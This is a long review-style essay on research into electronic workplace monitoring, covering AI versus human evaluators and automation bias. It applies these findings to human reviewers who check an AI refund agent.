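Monitoring is associated with stress at work but not in the laboratory. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. In another, they folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. Many such studies attach no pay or other consequence to the result, so volunteers have little to be stressed about.

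But the workplace studies could equally be overestimating the effects. In nearly all the laboratory studies, the researchers decided who would be monitored, but only three of the workplace studies were experiments. The others compared people or organizations that may already have differed, or asked workers how much monitoring they experienced and how they felt.

Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that simple, repetitive work is the easiest for employers to monitor. People may dislike such work whether or not software tracks it. Managers may also watch some people more closely because they already distrust them. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2025) interviewed a former manager in the Canadian government who thought colleagues had over-monitored staff they suspected of something or had a grudge against. In a survey, tension caused by that suspicion or grudge would look like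 an effect of monitoring.

Self-reports add another difficulty, because when one person rates both the monitoring and the stress, a bad week can raise both ratings. Workers also often don't know how much their employer records. Sum and colleagues interviewed a worker who learned from YouTube videos that the software on his computer could log his mouse movements, keystrokes and idle time, which his manager had not mentioned. In a survey, he would have reported more monitoring after watching the videos than before, even though the software had not changed.

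The mix of laboratory and workplace studies also makes it hard to tell how feedback changes the effects of monitoring. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was linked to much more stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27) than when it gave none (−0.02), and to much lower job satisfaction (−0.31 compared with −0.10). However, all the studies without feedback took place in laboratories, and all but one of those with feedback that measured stress took place at work. The difference may therefore reflect only the setting, so it is not a good reason to stop giving reviewers feedback.

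Their evidence that performance targets worsen the effect of monitoring on job satisfaction is weaker than they suggest. Monitoring with targets had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.08 for monitoring without them. But the first figure comes from two samples with a total of 120 people, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably.

### Transparency, invasiveness and purpose

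Ravid and colleagues argue that monitoring is too varied to have a single psychological effect, and they classify it by several characteristics. Transparency is how much workers know about the monitoring, from nothing to full details of what the employer records, when and why. Invasiveness is how far monitoring intrudes on privacy or restricts autonomy. It depends on what the employer tracks, how many things it tracks, whether the data identify individuals or only groups, what limits the employer accepts, and how much control workers have. Ravid and colleagues rank monitoring of thoughts, feelings or physiology as the most invasive, followed by monitoring of the body or its location, then monitoring of task performance.

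That ranking places tracking a refund reviewer's override rate among the least invasive forms of monitoring, and using a webcam to read her facial expressions among the most invasive. The override rate may still worry her more if her bonus depends on it. Reporting the rate only for her whole team would be even less invasive, but the shop could no longer tell which reviewer needed help.

Transparent and less invasive monitoring was associated with better attitudes among workers. The draft shows that the team measured this by comparing monitored people with each other, because many studies had no unmonitored group. The result is good evidence that openness is better than secrecy for employers who monitor anyway, but it doesn't show that workers like transparent monitoring as much as no monitoring.

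Openness about the reason for monitoring also seems to affect attitudes more than stress. In the draft, monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses had an average correlation of −0.20 with workers' attitudes. The average was −0.27 for monitoring with no stated purpose and 0.20 for monitoring meant to help workers develop, but each of these two figures comes from only three samples, and both intervals include zero. The correlation with stress stayed between 0.15 and 0.19 whether the purpose was performance, administration and safety, or unstated. No study of monitoring for development had measured stress.

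Managers may hide monitoring to avoid causing stress. A construction manager told Sum and colleagues that she hadn't informed staff about the GPS trackers in company vehicles because she believed that knowing would make them anxious. Her reasoning is plausible, since monitoring is associated with stress even when workers know its purpose. But her approach depends on staff never finding out, and workers in the same study said that secrecy itself made them anxious and suspicious of their employers.

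### Whether unfairness explains the harm

Justice theory predicts that monitoring damages trust and effort when workers consider it unfair, which depends on how the employer monitors. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring and perceived fairness had a correlation of only −0.04 across 10 samples, with wide variation among studies. This fits the theory reasonably well, since monitored workers would report less fairness on average if monitoring were unfair in itself.

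Researchers have tested several steps between monitoring and reduced effort. *Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice* (Alge, 2001) used an online laboratory simulation to vary what a system monitored and whether people had a say in its use. People considered monitoring fairer when it covered only job-relevant activities and when they had a say, largely because it then felt less like an invasion of privacy. *A Social Exchange Model of Employee Reactions to Electronic Performance Monitoring* (McNall and Roch, 2009) surveyed call-centre employees. Those who thought that their employer treated them respectfully and explained the monitoring properly also trusted their manager more. Alge's experiment supports a causal claim about fairness, but McNall and Roch's survey does not establish whether the perceived fairness or the trust came first.

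In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021) found in a survey that monitored employees broke more workplace rules, and in an experiment that people who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to cheat. They attribute this to a weaker sense of agency, arguing that people who feel controlled by someone else feel less responsible for their own conduct. Workers who thought their organization was fair lost less of their sense of agency.

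Fairness matters in both accounts, but for different reasons. In justice theory, a reviewer who is monitored unfairly withholds effort because she resents her employer. In Thiel and colleagues' account, she might bear no grudge and still let a bad refund through because getting it right no longer feels like her job. Explaining the dashboard politely might remove her resentment without restoring her sense of responsibility. Giving her real discretion over cases would be a more direct remedy. Applying this to reviewers is an inference, since the experiment tested cheating, not error detection.

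*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 crowdworkers in Europe, who do small paid tasks for clients online, outside conventional employment, at three points in time. Those who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, less fairness and more concern about privacy, and these judgements predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. The damage to trust and fairness was worse when workers felt that the system took their work out of context. An override rate that ignores how hard the cases were would take work out of context in this way.

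Asking the same people three times is better than asking once, because it helps show which attitude came first. It doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a client who monitors workers heavily and pays them late. The survey also measured intentions to resist, which people don't always act on.

*The power of precision* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It analysed several waves of data from workers in conventional employment and found that algorithmic monitoring and performance management raised perceived fairness, which supported well-being at work. The effect was stronger where the algorithms were transparent.

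These findings may be compatible. A conventional employee may see the algorithm's accurate records as an improvement on a boss who has favourites, while a crowdworker may have no manager who could explain the figures or put them in context. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would fit Leventhal's criteria, which include accuracy and the chance to correct a decision. Either way, Deng and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that staff will resent every form of monitoring.

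Monitoring often leads to decisions, and people react badly when algorithms make them. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 365 effect sizes from 73 samples with 24,578 people. Algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of justice, fairness and trust, and also made organizations less attractive. How strongly people reacted depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. The outcomes include whether people would pursue a job with the organization, so at least part of this evidence concerns applicants. An applicant rejected by an unfamiliar company is in a different position from a reviewer who is tracked on their own manager's dashboard and may know what its figures leave out.

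Alge's result on participation suggests that consulting staff can also make monitoring fairer. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) surveyed workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries for the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*. Workers whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. The survey covered AI at work in general, not only monitoring. Firms that consult their staff probably also treat them better in other ways, which likely explains some of the difference.

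### How workers get round monitoring

Interviews can show what people do about monitoring in more detail than a correlation between surveillance and "resistance" can. Sum and colleagues interviewed 10 workers and managers in several countries and analysed 200 Reddit posts from 2019 to 2022. Some posters and interviewees thought monitoring could be useful for training and accountability, but many more described stress, distrust and ways of fooling the software.

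Some of these methods are very simple. One person on Reddit had used a fan, a steel bar, a plastic container, duct tape and a rock to build a device that kept a computer mouse moving. A marketing coordinator reported that a colleague clicked at random on the screen after finishing her work so that the tracker would count her as busy. The former government manager had slowed down on each case and called out-of-service numbers. The software would have recorded all three as activity, though none was useful work.

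For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouses and interviewed 16 workers, who called their ways of handling the tracking system "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw factory workers play as they competed to beat their production quotas. The games made dull work bearable and gave workers a feeling of control, but they also increased output for the company. On this view, a worker can resist a metric and cooperate with her employer at the same time, so a survey question about whether she complies will miss part of her behavior.

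Faulty measurements can also destroy trust in the monitoring itself. A customer-service worker told Sum and colleagues that software had flagged her three times in one call for anger she says she never felt. An online English teacher lost points for looking away from the camera to reach for a teaching prop, and her pay depended on the score. Ravid and colleagues would rank the monitoring in both cases as the most invasive kind because it was supposed to read the workers' feelings.

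Managers also grew more distrustful. One restaurant manager who could watch his staff on his phone said he was addicted to the footage. When he saw someone standing still, he would assume they were lazy without knowing what had happened a minute earlier. Monitoring seems to have made him lose the trust he had in his staff, although employers often treat it as a substitute for trust.

Interviews like these can't show how common these reactions are. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male and American, and 78 of the 200 posts came from two forums with openly anti-employer politics. The recruitment advertisement used the word "surveillance", which Sum and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people with worse experiences. They accepted that bias because they wanted to study resistance. The accounts are most useful as evidence of how a metric can fail.

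They are also among the few accounts of monitored workers whose job was to check AI. The outcomes Siegel and colleagues pooled don't include how many errors reviewers caught in AI output or how many false alarms they raised, and half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Monitoring could therefore lead a reviewer to overturn fewer sound decisions but miss more faulty ones, and its correlation with "performance" could still be zero.

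Sum and colleagues interviewed ten people, including an engineer in India who had a second job evaluating a chatbot's answers from home. His employer used software that took screenshots and gave him a productivity score. He learned from colleagues that he could be removed from the project if his score fell below 85%, but not how the software calculated it. An earlier system had recorded only how long he spent on each prompt. He could finish one in two minutes and do something else for five before clicking "submit", and the seven minutes would have looked like careful checking on a dashboard.

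## Experiments that replace a human evaluator with an AI

Most of the pooled studies compare monitored workers with unmonitored ones, so they provide little evidence about whether it matters who does the monitoring. Newer experiments keep the work the same and vary whether a person or an AI evaluates it, or at least which one participants believe is evaluating them. Similarly, in the refund shop, a manager could read a sample of the reviewer's decisions each week, or an AI could score all of them.

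An AI evaluator would be far cheaper than a human one. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) had ChatGPT and three graduate students grade the same set of about 4,000 image captions. ChatGPT cost $11.67 and required a day of programming. The students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours.

The saving from replacing a human evaluator with an AI is worth less if people do worse work for the AI. Moritz and colleagues' pooled studies found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair, but a worker who dislikes an evaluator may still work just as hard for it. So it matters whether an experiment measured what people did or only what they thought.

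### Writing for an AI grader

Almog and colleagues measured behaviour by paying 208 Americans to caption 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half of them that a graduate student would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. The criteria for both groups were interest, effort and accuracy, and a caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. The number of bonuses was the same under both graders, so people who expected ChatGPT to be lenient had no reason to expect more of them.

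Each participant wrote 20 captions. Those writing for a ChatGPT grader wrote longer captions than those writing for a human grader (an average of 251 characters compared with 229), spent less time on each (85 seconds compared with 94), and pasted text into more of them (20.1% compared with 10.4%). Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool such as a chatbot, and pasting accounts for the difference in time. Only 26 people pasted text in nearly every round. The gap in pasting is equivalent to about ten extra habitual pasters in the ChatGPT group, so it is less certain than it looks from the number of captions.

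When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both the students and ChatGPT gave higher marks to those written for a person than to those written for ChatGPT, by between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation. Before accounting for length, the students gave slightly higher marks to captions written for ChatGPT (5.07 out of 9, compared with 4.97), while ChatGPT gave higher marks to those written for a person (6.32 compared with 6.05). Longer captions tend to get higher marks, with the students giving about one more point for every extra 100 characters. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so the students should have marked them about 0.2 points higher, but the difference was only 0.1.

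That adjustment is debatable because the choice of grader affected the length. The ChatGPT group's captions were marginally better for a client who wants detail and trusts the students' marks, but a client who has to read them all might reasonably call the extra length padding.

Almog and colleagues also asked people how happy a high score made them, regardless of the bonus. The average was 4.41 out of 5 with a human grader and 4.09 with ChatGPT. A high score from a person may therefore be a small reward in itself, which employers give up when they automate grading.

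### Volunteers who care about the cause, and those who care less

*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,491 online volunteers to write a fundraising message for a food bank. The researchers told some volunteers that a group of people would judge their message and others that an AI would. Some volunteers in each condition could also earn up to $1 depending on their score, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The main measure of effort was writing time, which the researchers recorded without announcing it.

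Across all the volunteers, expecting an AI evaluator made little difference to how long they spent writing. A typical message took about five minutes. Those with a bonus at stake wrote for 23 seconds less when they expected an AI to judge them, and those without one wrote for 7 seconds less. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

Abel and colleagues planned in advance to compare volunteers by their commitment to the cause. Volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how far the US government should prioritize food shortages over other social problems. The dividing line was 80, so volunteers in the less committed half could still have rated the issue a high priority. In that half, AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 seconds without a bonus and 40 seconds with one, or 12% to 14% (the abstract gives 11% to 14%). It had no detectable effect on the more committed half.

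The lost time alone probably did little harm to the messages. Writing for 162 seconds longer was associated with a quality improvement of only 0.08 standard deviations, so 40 seconds would correspond to about 0.02. But human raters scored the messages of less committed, unpaid volunteers 3.5 points out of 100 (0.13 standard deviations) lower under AI evaluation. These volunteers may have taken less care as well as less time. Those with a bonus showed no similar drop.

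Volunteers considered the AI less fair and less transparent than human judges, and above all worse at recognising an effective message. This last belief accounted for about a quarter of the drop in time spent by the less committed volunteers. Doing less is sensible if the grader can't recognise a better message, because improving the message then earns nothing extra. But the committed volunteers had just as low an opinion of the AI and kept working, so their opinion of it would not have predicted their effort well.

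The researchers also tried to make the AI seem more human by telling some unpaid volunteers, truthfully, that it would look for sympathetic, emotionally powerful and relatable messages. These volunteers expected it to reward emotional language more, but they didn't consider it fairer or better at the job, and they didn't work harder.

### Criticism from an AI

A week later, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers whether their message had ranked above or below the median, and invited them to write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among those who had never had a bonus at stake, people ranked below the median by the AI spent about 13 seconds (20%) less on the slogan than those ranked below it by human raters. This difference was of borderline statistical significance. There was no significant difference among people ranked above the median.

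Four experiments by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, published in *Communications Psychology* in 2024, provide stronger evidence that people take criticism worse from an AI. Together they had nearly 1,200 participants. Dean (2024) describes them for Cornell University in *Study: More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees*. In two of the experiments, groups brainstormed ideas for a theme park, and each person then worked alone on one part of it. Either a research assistant or a supposed AI, shown on Zoom as "AI Technology Feed", monitored them. After several minutes, the monitor told them they weren't coming up with enough ideas and should try harder.

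People who thought an AI was monitoring them produced fewer ideas, although Dean doesn't report how many fewer. In a survey after one of the experiments, more than 30% criticised the AI's monitoring, while about 7% criticised the research assistant's. Both groups received the same message, so its content can't explain the difference. But both groups were criticised as well as monitored, so people may have objected more to the AI's criticism than to its monitoring.

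The other two experiments measured opinions. In one, people wrote about a time when either a person or an AI had monitored and evaluated them. Those who wrote about an AI reported less autonomy and more resistance. This evidence is weaker because the two groups were remembering different situations, and jobs with AI monitoring may be worse in other ways.

In the last experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre where people or an AI would analyse a sample of their calls. When the aim was to evaluate them, AI monitoring made them feel less autonomous and more inclined to quit than human monitoring did, but these differences disappeared when the aim was to give them feedback to help them develop. This is encouraging for employers who want to use AI for coaching, but the job was imaginary. The experiment also did not test whether a developmental purpose would have prevented the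 drop in theme-park ideas.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) seems to contradict Schlund and Zitek. In five experiments, people accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily when only technology did it than when people were involved. They worried less about negative judgements and so felt more autonomous. Both sets of findings may hold if people prefer software to humans for recording their behaviour but not for criticising it. A smartwatch only counts steps, whereas the theme-park AI told people that their work wasn't good enough. If so, the refund reviewer might prefer a private display of her own error rate to a manager's comments, but prefer the manager's comments to warnings from an AI.

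### Control by an algorithm and trust in the manager

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) measured both effort and trust in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*. They paired 244 workers with 244 managers, nearly all of them students. In five 90-second rounds, the workers moved sliders on a screen to an exact midpoint. For each correct slider, the worker and the manager each earned six euro cents.

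Before every round, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to set a minimum, which was 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the group. A worker who fell short earned nothing for that round. The algorithm decided at random, but the workers didn't know this.

Workers averaged about 28 sliders per round. They placed 2.4 more when their manager imposed a minimum than when the manager didn't. When an algorithm made the decision, a minimum added only 0.2, which could easily be chance. The height of the minimum made no detectable difference.

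Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a manager or an algorithm had imposed it, so this result doesn't show that people work harder for a human boss. The difference came from workers who faced no minimum, who placed about two fewer sliders when a manager had made that choice than when an algorithm had. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had expected the reverse, because a manager who chooses not to impose a minimum shows trust, and workers might respond by working harder.

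Three things make this result less certain. In a practice round before anyone faced a minimum, the workers later assigned to the algorithm placed 1.7 more sliders on average than the others, and the main estimate doesn't adjust for that. Managers also chose when to impose a minimum, so the workers they controlled may have differed from those they left alone. Finally, the difference between the effects of human and algorithmic control was just short of statistical significance.

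After the last round, each pair played a trust game, which economists use to measure trust by what people do with money. The worker and the manager each start with 100 points. The worker can send the manager any number of her points, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The manager then decides how many to send back. If the worker sends all 100, the manager has 400, and splitting them evenly would leave each with 200. But the manager could also keep all 400 and leave the worker with nothing. Sending points makes the worker vulnerable to someone she can't control, which is close to how Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust.

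Workers sent 56 points on average. Those who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, but the minimum had no detectable effect on the amount sent. The analysis found no significant difference between control by a manager and control by an algorithm, although the paper's abstract mentions only human control. Only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing, so the finding about whether workers sent anything depends on a small group, and the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two kinds of control.

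If the result holds up, an employer can't protect its staff's trust just by having software make the unpopular decisions. Some workers may have blamed their manager for the minimum even though the manager had no say in it. In the refund shop, a reviewer who resents an AI's scores may likewise blame the manager who shows them to her.

The workers' opinions did not match their output. They reported less motivation when a manager set the minimum than when an algorithm did (3.4 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale), and they considered the manager's minimum less benevolent. If Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had relied on a questionnaire, they might have concluded that human control was worse for performance.

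### What the public thinks of AI supervision

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) measured only opinions, but its sample of 2,172 Dutch adults was much more representative. Participants read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory and rated the worker's job. They then learned that the factory was introducing a safety system to watch for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and rated the job again. Depending on the version they read, human supervisors, AI alone, or both together did the monitoring.

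Respondents thought the worker would be less satisfied under AI than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. They also thought the worker would find the job less meaningful (by 0.11 standard deviations) and less socially useful (by 0.10). They considered the AI system about as effective as human supervisors, but rated it about 0.4 standard deviations lower on both respect for dignity and respect for privacy.

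The hybrid system, which kept people involved, reduced expected satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations and had nearly the same effects as AI alone on everything else, including dignity and privacy. Nikolova had expected it to fall between the other two. Adding a human supervisor to an AI monitoring system therefore may not make it acceptable.

Respondents were making predictions about somebody else's job, and roughly half of them weren't working. People may be bad at predicting how they would feel after six months with such a system, let alone how a factory worker would. The results are more useful for judging how the public would receive AI monitoring than for predicting how it would change anyone's work.

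### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | What depended on the evaluation | Effect of AI compared with a human | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almog and colleagues | Writing captions | $1 bonuses | Captions 10% longer, with more pasting; lower quality at a given length | Behaviour |
| Abel and colleagues | Writing a fundraising message | Nothing, or up to $11 | 12–14% less writing time among the less committed | Behaviour and opinion |
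| Schlund and Zitek, as described by Dean | Generating ideas | Criticism | Fewer ideas, more complaints | Behaviour and opinion |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | Placing sliders | Pay for the round | No gain from control, compared with 2.4 sliders under a manager | Behaviour and opinion |
| Nikolova | None (rating a described job) | Safety advice | 0.15 standard deviations lower expected satisfaction | Opinion |

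Some of the variation probably comes from differences between the tasks. Anyone can see whether a slider is at the midpoint, so a worker has no reason to fear that an algorithm will miscount. Whether a fundraising message is moving is a matter of judgement, and volunteers doubted that an AI could recognise one that was. The refund reviewer does both kinds of work. She would probably accept an AI's verdict on whether she noticed a duplicate payment, but not on whether she was right to believe a customer's story.

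People also adapt their work to what they think an evaluator wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports this across 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, mostly about selecting candidates. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. When they expected an AI to assess them, they described a more analytical approach (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and a less intuitive one. They believed an AI would reward analysis. The longer captions could have a similar explanation, since Almog and colleagues suspect people expected a human grader to prefer concise ones. If so, some of the apparent loss of effort or quality comes from wrong guesses about how the work would be marked.

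A bonus made people write for longer under either kind of evaluator, but it didn't remove the disadvantage of using an AI. If people slack off because they expect an AI to grade unreliably, AI evaluation should reduce effort more when their pay depends on the grade. Abel and colleagues' results for all volunteers are in that direction, with AI evaluation reducing writing time by 23 seconds with a bonus and 7 without. But among the less committed volunteers, who account for most of the effect, the reductions were almost identical.

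People's reactions also depend on the purpose of the monitoring, although a good purpose doesn't always prevent objections. Schlund and Zitek's participants didn't object more to AI than to a human when the purpose was to help them improve, but Nikolova's respondents still objected to a system meant to keep a worker safe. One difference is that Schlund and Zitek's call-centre AI analysed a sample of calls, whereas Nikolova's factory system watched continuously for signs of fatigue. The factory system would be well above the call-centre one in Ravid and colleagues' ranking of monitoring by invasiveness.

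People's concern about hunger protected their effort in Abel and colleagues' experiment, but other kinds of motivation may not. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a field experiment in which the most intrinsically motivated workers reacted worst to monitoring. Those workers may have been motivated by enjoyment of the work, whereas Abel and colleagues measured how much people cared about hunger, not how much they enjoyed writing. Someone who wants the food bank to raise money has a reason to write well whoever grades the message, but any evaluator may spoil the work for someone who does it for enjoyment. A reviewer who cares whether customers get the right refund may therefore keep up their effort under AI scoring better than one who likes solving puzzles.

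### From writing captions to checking AI work

None of these five studies asked people to find errors in an AI's output. Someone writing a caption can't miss an error or raise a false alarm, so the experiments can't show whether an AI evaluator would change a reviewer's sensitivity or criterion. Professional tennis is a closer match because an AI system reviewed umpires' calls, but Almog and colleagues point out that there had been no earlier human review to compare it with.

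The results do suggest ways AI scoring could harm checking. A reviewer who doubts that the AI can recognise a subtle catch has less reason to look for one, just as the less committed volunteers had less reason to improve their messages. She would still look for duplicate payments, which she expects any evaluator to notice. Her doubts may also be justified, because a scoring system built on the same model as the refund agent could make the same errors and mark a correct override as a mistake.

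The captions suggest a different problem. Suppose the shop asks its reviewer to explain each decision in a note, and an AI grades the notes. She might write longer notes and paste more of them from a chatbot. The notes would look thorough, but the shop would be getting another AI's opinion instead of the independent human check it pays for.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) comes closer to reviewing because workers had to decide whether to accept an AI's recommendations. They sorted items into categories and could switch from their own first answer to the AI's. When they knew that a human-resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI, their reliance fell by 14%, from 30.5% to about 26%. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points from 79.1% because they rejected good advice more often. Both fell even though the specialist could also see their accuracy.

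The specialist was a person, so the experiment doesn't show how workers would respond to an AI observer. But the workers apparently expected a person to think less of them for using AI, and people in the captions experiment pasted text about half as often when a person was grading. Raveendhran and Fast's participants also worried less about judgement when no person was involved. An AI evaluator might therefore make a reviewer less embarrassed about agreeing with the refund agent. That would help if she would otherwise have overruled a correct agent to look diligent, but it could also make her more likely to accept the agent's mistakes.

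## Experiments on whether being observed improves checking

In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Aiello and Kolb, participants entered data alone, alongside other people or as members of a close-knit group, while software monitored some of them. Highly skilled participants keyed more entries when monitored, and low-skilled participants keyed fewer. This pattern fits social facilitation theory, which holds that being observed improves people's performance on tasks they find easy and worsens it on tasks they find hard. Unmonitored participants and members of close-knit groups were the least stressed.

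For some participants, the software tracked only the group's output. Aiello and Kolb saw no sign that these people left the work to others. A shop might therefore be able to track its refund reviewers as a team, which is less invasive than tracking each person, without reducing their effort.

The typing experiment is less informative about whether monitoring would improve reviewers' checking. Typing more entries usually means getting more done, but a reviewer who clears more cases may just be reading less of each. Vigilance experiments are closer to reviewing because participants have to detect rare signals, and researchers can count hits and false alarms separately.

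### Watching for signals under supervision

In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) tested supervision on National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss, Texas. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth for 135 minutes, facing a ring of 20 red lamps that lit one after another. The trainee had to press a button whenever a lamp failed to light, which happened twelve times an hour. A lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited 20 of the trainees about four times each, while another 20 worked unsupervised.

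The supervised trainees detected more of the failures, and the visitor's rank made no significant difference. Both groups still got worse over time, so supervision did not prevent the vigilance decrement.

But the visitors also pointed out failures that the trainees missed, and they always stayed until at least one lamp had failed. Four visits would cover at least 4 of the session's 27 failures, and trainees had good reason to concentrate while a superior was in the booth. Some of the improvement may have come from better detection during the visits.

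Being told about mistakes probably doesn't explain the result by itself. In another of their 14 experiments, Bergum and Lehr used lights to show trainees whether they had caught or missed each signal, and detection did not improve significantly. Paying 20 cents for each detection and deducting 20 cents for each miss helped only for the first 20 minutes. In a later session without payments, these trainees ended up doing worse than others who had never been paid. Ten-minute breaks worked much better, keeping detection almost constant over 90 minutes of watching. Giving tired reviewers breaks might therefore improve their checking more than paying them bonuses.

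Bergum and Lehr's results cover correct detections but not false alarms, so the supervised trainees may have been more attentive or just more willing to press the button. More recent experiments have mainly found changes in false alarms. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2017) found that people raised fewer false alarms and responded faster when a supervisory figure was present.

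*Facilitating Sustained Attention* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018) tested whether an observer has to be judging people to help them, using a 24-minute vigilance task with 132 participants. Those with an evaluator present raised significantly fewer false alarms than those working alone, but having someone merely present brought no significant improvement. A colleague who is working rather than evaluating can also help. In *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload* (Claypoole and Szalma, 2018), 100 people did a vigilance task either alone or beside someone working independently. Those working beside someone raised fewer false alarms and found the work less demanding, and they were no more stressed. For a refund shop, seating reviewers together would be a cheap alternative to closer supervision.

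Claypoole and Szalma (2019), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and sustained attention*, examined monitoring by technology, which is closer to the refund dashboard. Experiments in this area suggest that electronic monitoring can also improve performance on vigilance tasks.

A fall in false alarms may only mean that reviewers have adopted a stricter criterion, so they flag fewer items overall. If a reviewer's false-alarm rate drops from 10% to 5% while her hit rate drops from 80% to 68%, her sensitivity, or ability to tell errors from correct work, hasn't changed. Claypoole and Szalma emphasise improvements in false alarms and speed, which are weak evidence that a supervisor would help a reviewer catch more of an AI agent's mistakes.

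An observer's remarks may also affect the criterion. In a vigilance experiment with 236 people, unsupportive remarks made participants more reluctant to report a signal than supportive remarks did. A manager's discouraging comments about a reviewer's figures could therefore reduce the number of overrides, including correct ones.

These experiments also give little support to the idea that being observed helps people on easy tasks and hurts them on hard ones. One experiment with ten conditions varied the kind of social presence and the difficulty of a vigilance task. Several kinds of presence improved performance, and the task's difficulty did not change the effect. In another experiment, people did mental arithmetic faster when an onlooker paid attention without judging them, and the gain was larger on harder problems.

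This seems to conflict with Aiello and Kolb's result, perhaps because monitoring affects people differently when a task is difficult than when they lack skill. The researchers made the vigilance task harder by showing events at a faster rate, which strains attention without making the task unfamiliar, whereas a low-skilled typist has not yet learned the right responses. If that explains the difference, monitoring would be riskier for a newly hired refund reviewer than for an experienced one with a heavy caseload. None of these experiments tested that.

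### Accountability for checking the automation

In a vigilance task, people have to notice the signals themselves. A reviewer of AI output also sees the machine's answer and may act on it without checking. Psychologists who studied this problem in aviation distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

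In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often 80 students made each error on a simulated flight task. The students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

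Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, judging that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Low trust in a system therefore does not guarantee that people will check it. The aid was still useful overall, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 among those without it.

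How well accountability remedies this kind of overreliance seems to depend on what people feel accountable for. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in automated cockpits and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. When the researchers analysed the data afterwards, they found that what mattered was whether pilots had internalised a sense of accountability.

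*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* similarly reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was right and made fewer automation-related errors. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. If so, an employer would gain more by hiring conscientious reviewers than by announcing that it will hold everyone accountable. Pilots may also respond less than other people to an experimenter's demands because they are already responsible for the flight as part of their job.

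Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) provided stronger evidence by varying what people were accountable for. People accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. In the refund shop, the equivalent would be to hold a reviewer responsible for whether customers received the right refund. The result doesn't support tracking her review time or override rate, because neither measures accuracy or overall performance.

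There is little other evidence. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the 2000 experiment as part of the evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation.

### When an evaluator can see reliance on AI

The largest of these experiments on checking AI under observation produced the drop in reliance and accuracy reported in David Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for a 30-minute job. All had experience of data annotation or similar work. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited to do it again for $20.

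Each worker categorised 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. The worker then saw an AI's answer and, if it differed from their own, could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that it did well on some images people find hard but could get ones that look easy wrong.

A human-resources specialist, also hired on Upwork, scored the workers to help decide whom to invite back. For a third of the workers, the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Half of this group also learned that Almog had assured the specialist of their good record on the platform. Almog told everyone that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate each person would be on the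 same task with the same AI.

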